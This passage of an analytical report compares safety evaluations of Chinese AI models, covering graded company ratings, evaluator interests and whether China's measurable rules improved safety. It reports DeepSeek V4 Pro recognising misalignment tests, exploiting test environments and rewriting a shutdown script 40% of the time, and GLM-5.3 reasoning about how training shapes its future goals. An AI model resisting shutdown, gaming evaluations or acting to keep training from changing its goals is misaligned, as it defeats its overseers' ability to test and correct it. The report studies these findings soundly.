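Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where both beat Meta. This category includes tests for harmful answers, watermarks on AI-generated content and protection of users' privacy, all of which overlap with Chinese rules. Both companies failed risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities. Chinese rules don't require such testing. The reviewers likewise said that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

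The pattern fits the idea that binding rules shape company behaviour, but DeepSeek follows the same rules and got only a D- on current harms. Mistral, a French company, had the worst overall score, so neglect of frontier risks is not limited to developers under Chinese rules.

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, while Z.ai did. A company that tests its models in private could get the same F as one that never tests them. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Z.ai delayed releasing its weights, Moonshot filtered its training data or Concordia published its evaluation of DeepSeek. The grades are best read as a record of what Chinese companies had made public before those voluntary measures. Z.ai and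 DeepSeek had both fallen from a D the previous winter.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour in a test is useful evidence only if it would behave similarly outside the test. Concordia found that DeepSeek V4 Pro often recognised standard tests of misalignment and resistance to shutdown, and advised interpreting those results cautiously. The model also tended to look for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem as intended, although Concordia found few outright shortcuts.

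A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would, so the 40% rate at which DeepSeek's model rewrote a shutdown script could be an underestimate or an overestimate. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognise a safety test and then wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. DeepSeek's model might similarly have treated the shutdown as an obstacle in a puzzle. The result shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

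Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found a related problem in Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Its paper *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) reports that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will affect later models. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but a model with a bad goal could use the same reasoning to keep its developers from training that goal away.

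This matters more to a regulator than another wrong answer on a list of questions. A model that reasons this way could behave well in training because of what it expects training to do, and a test of its answers would not reveal why. The filing test would be very unlikely to detect this reasoning. Apollo's finding shows that a model with this behaviour can pass through China's system, but not that Chinese rules caused the behaviour or that it is common.

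### Who is doing the testing

Each evaluator has an interest in the result. When NIST published CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His department promotes American technology, so it benefits when Chinese models look unsafe. CAICT answers to a ministry that wants a strong Chinese industry, and according to ChinAI, CAICT anonymises most of its results. The Future of Life Institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and has little reason to grade generously.

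None of this makes their measurements wrong. Results deserve extra weight when they go against the evaluator's interests, as CAISI's high rating of GLM-5.2's abilities does, or when evaluators with different interests share them. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT tested Chinese coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, had no obvious reason to exaggerate this, whereas an American agency might have been pleased to publish it.

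### Whether measurable rules produced safer models

If officials and companies respond mainly to what the state measures, Chinese models should do best on political content and worst on loss of control. The evidence partly fits this prediction.

| Risk | Measurable demand in China | What outside tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Yes, through filing | Heavy control in Chinese, much lighter in other languages for Kimi K2 Thinking |
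| Cyber misuse | None that binds developers | Weak safeguards in most coding models CAICT tested; Kimi K3 attempted offensive tasks |
| Biological and chemical misuse | None that binds developers | Weak refusals across the industry in 2025; DeepSeek's safeguards improved in 2026 but remained easy to bypass |
| Loss of control | None that binds developers | No clear improvement across the industry by early 2026 |

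The first row is the strongest evidence that a rule changed a model, because Kimi's behaviour varied with language roughly as you would expect from the rule. It shows where control is strict but not how much control has increased. Regulators introduced the Interim Measures when Chinese chatbots were just appearing, so there is no long record of unregulated ones to compare with today's.

China's directives explain improvements in misuse safeguards less well. These safeguards improved across the models Concordia monitors, including foreign ones, even though China had no pass mark for any of the risks involved. Companies may have copied each other or responded to customers. Content rules may have helped indirectly by making Chinese developers build teams and tools for training refusals, but the tests can't separate that effect from the other possible causes.

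Chinese developers' lack of progress on loss of control may be due to the lack of a measurable requirement. A simpler explanation is that nobody knows how to solve the problem. Foreign developers did poorly too, and even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+ for existential safety. If China had set a pass mark, developers might have produced models that were better at passing the test but no easier to control.

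CAICT has started to build such a test. AI Safety in China reports that the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its older tests of content and resistance to attack. Regulators do not require a model to score well before release. If they did, researchers could compare Chinese models released before and after the change with foreign open-weight models of similar ability. They would need questions that CAICT had never published, since developers would have trained on the published ones.
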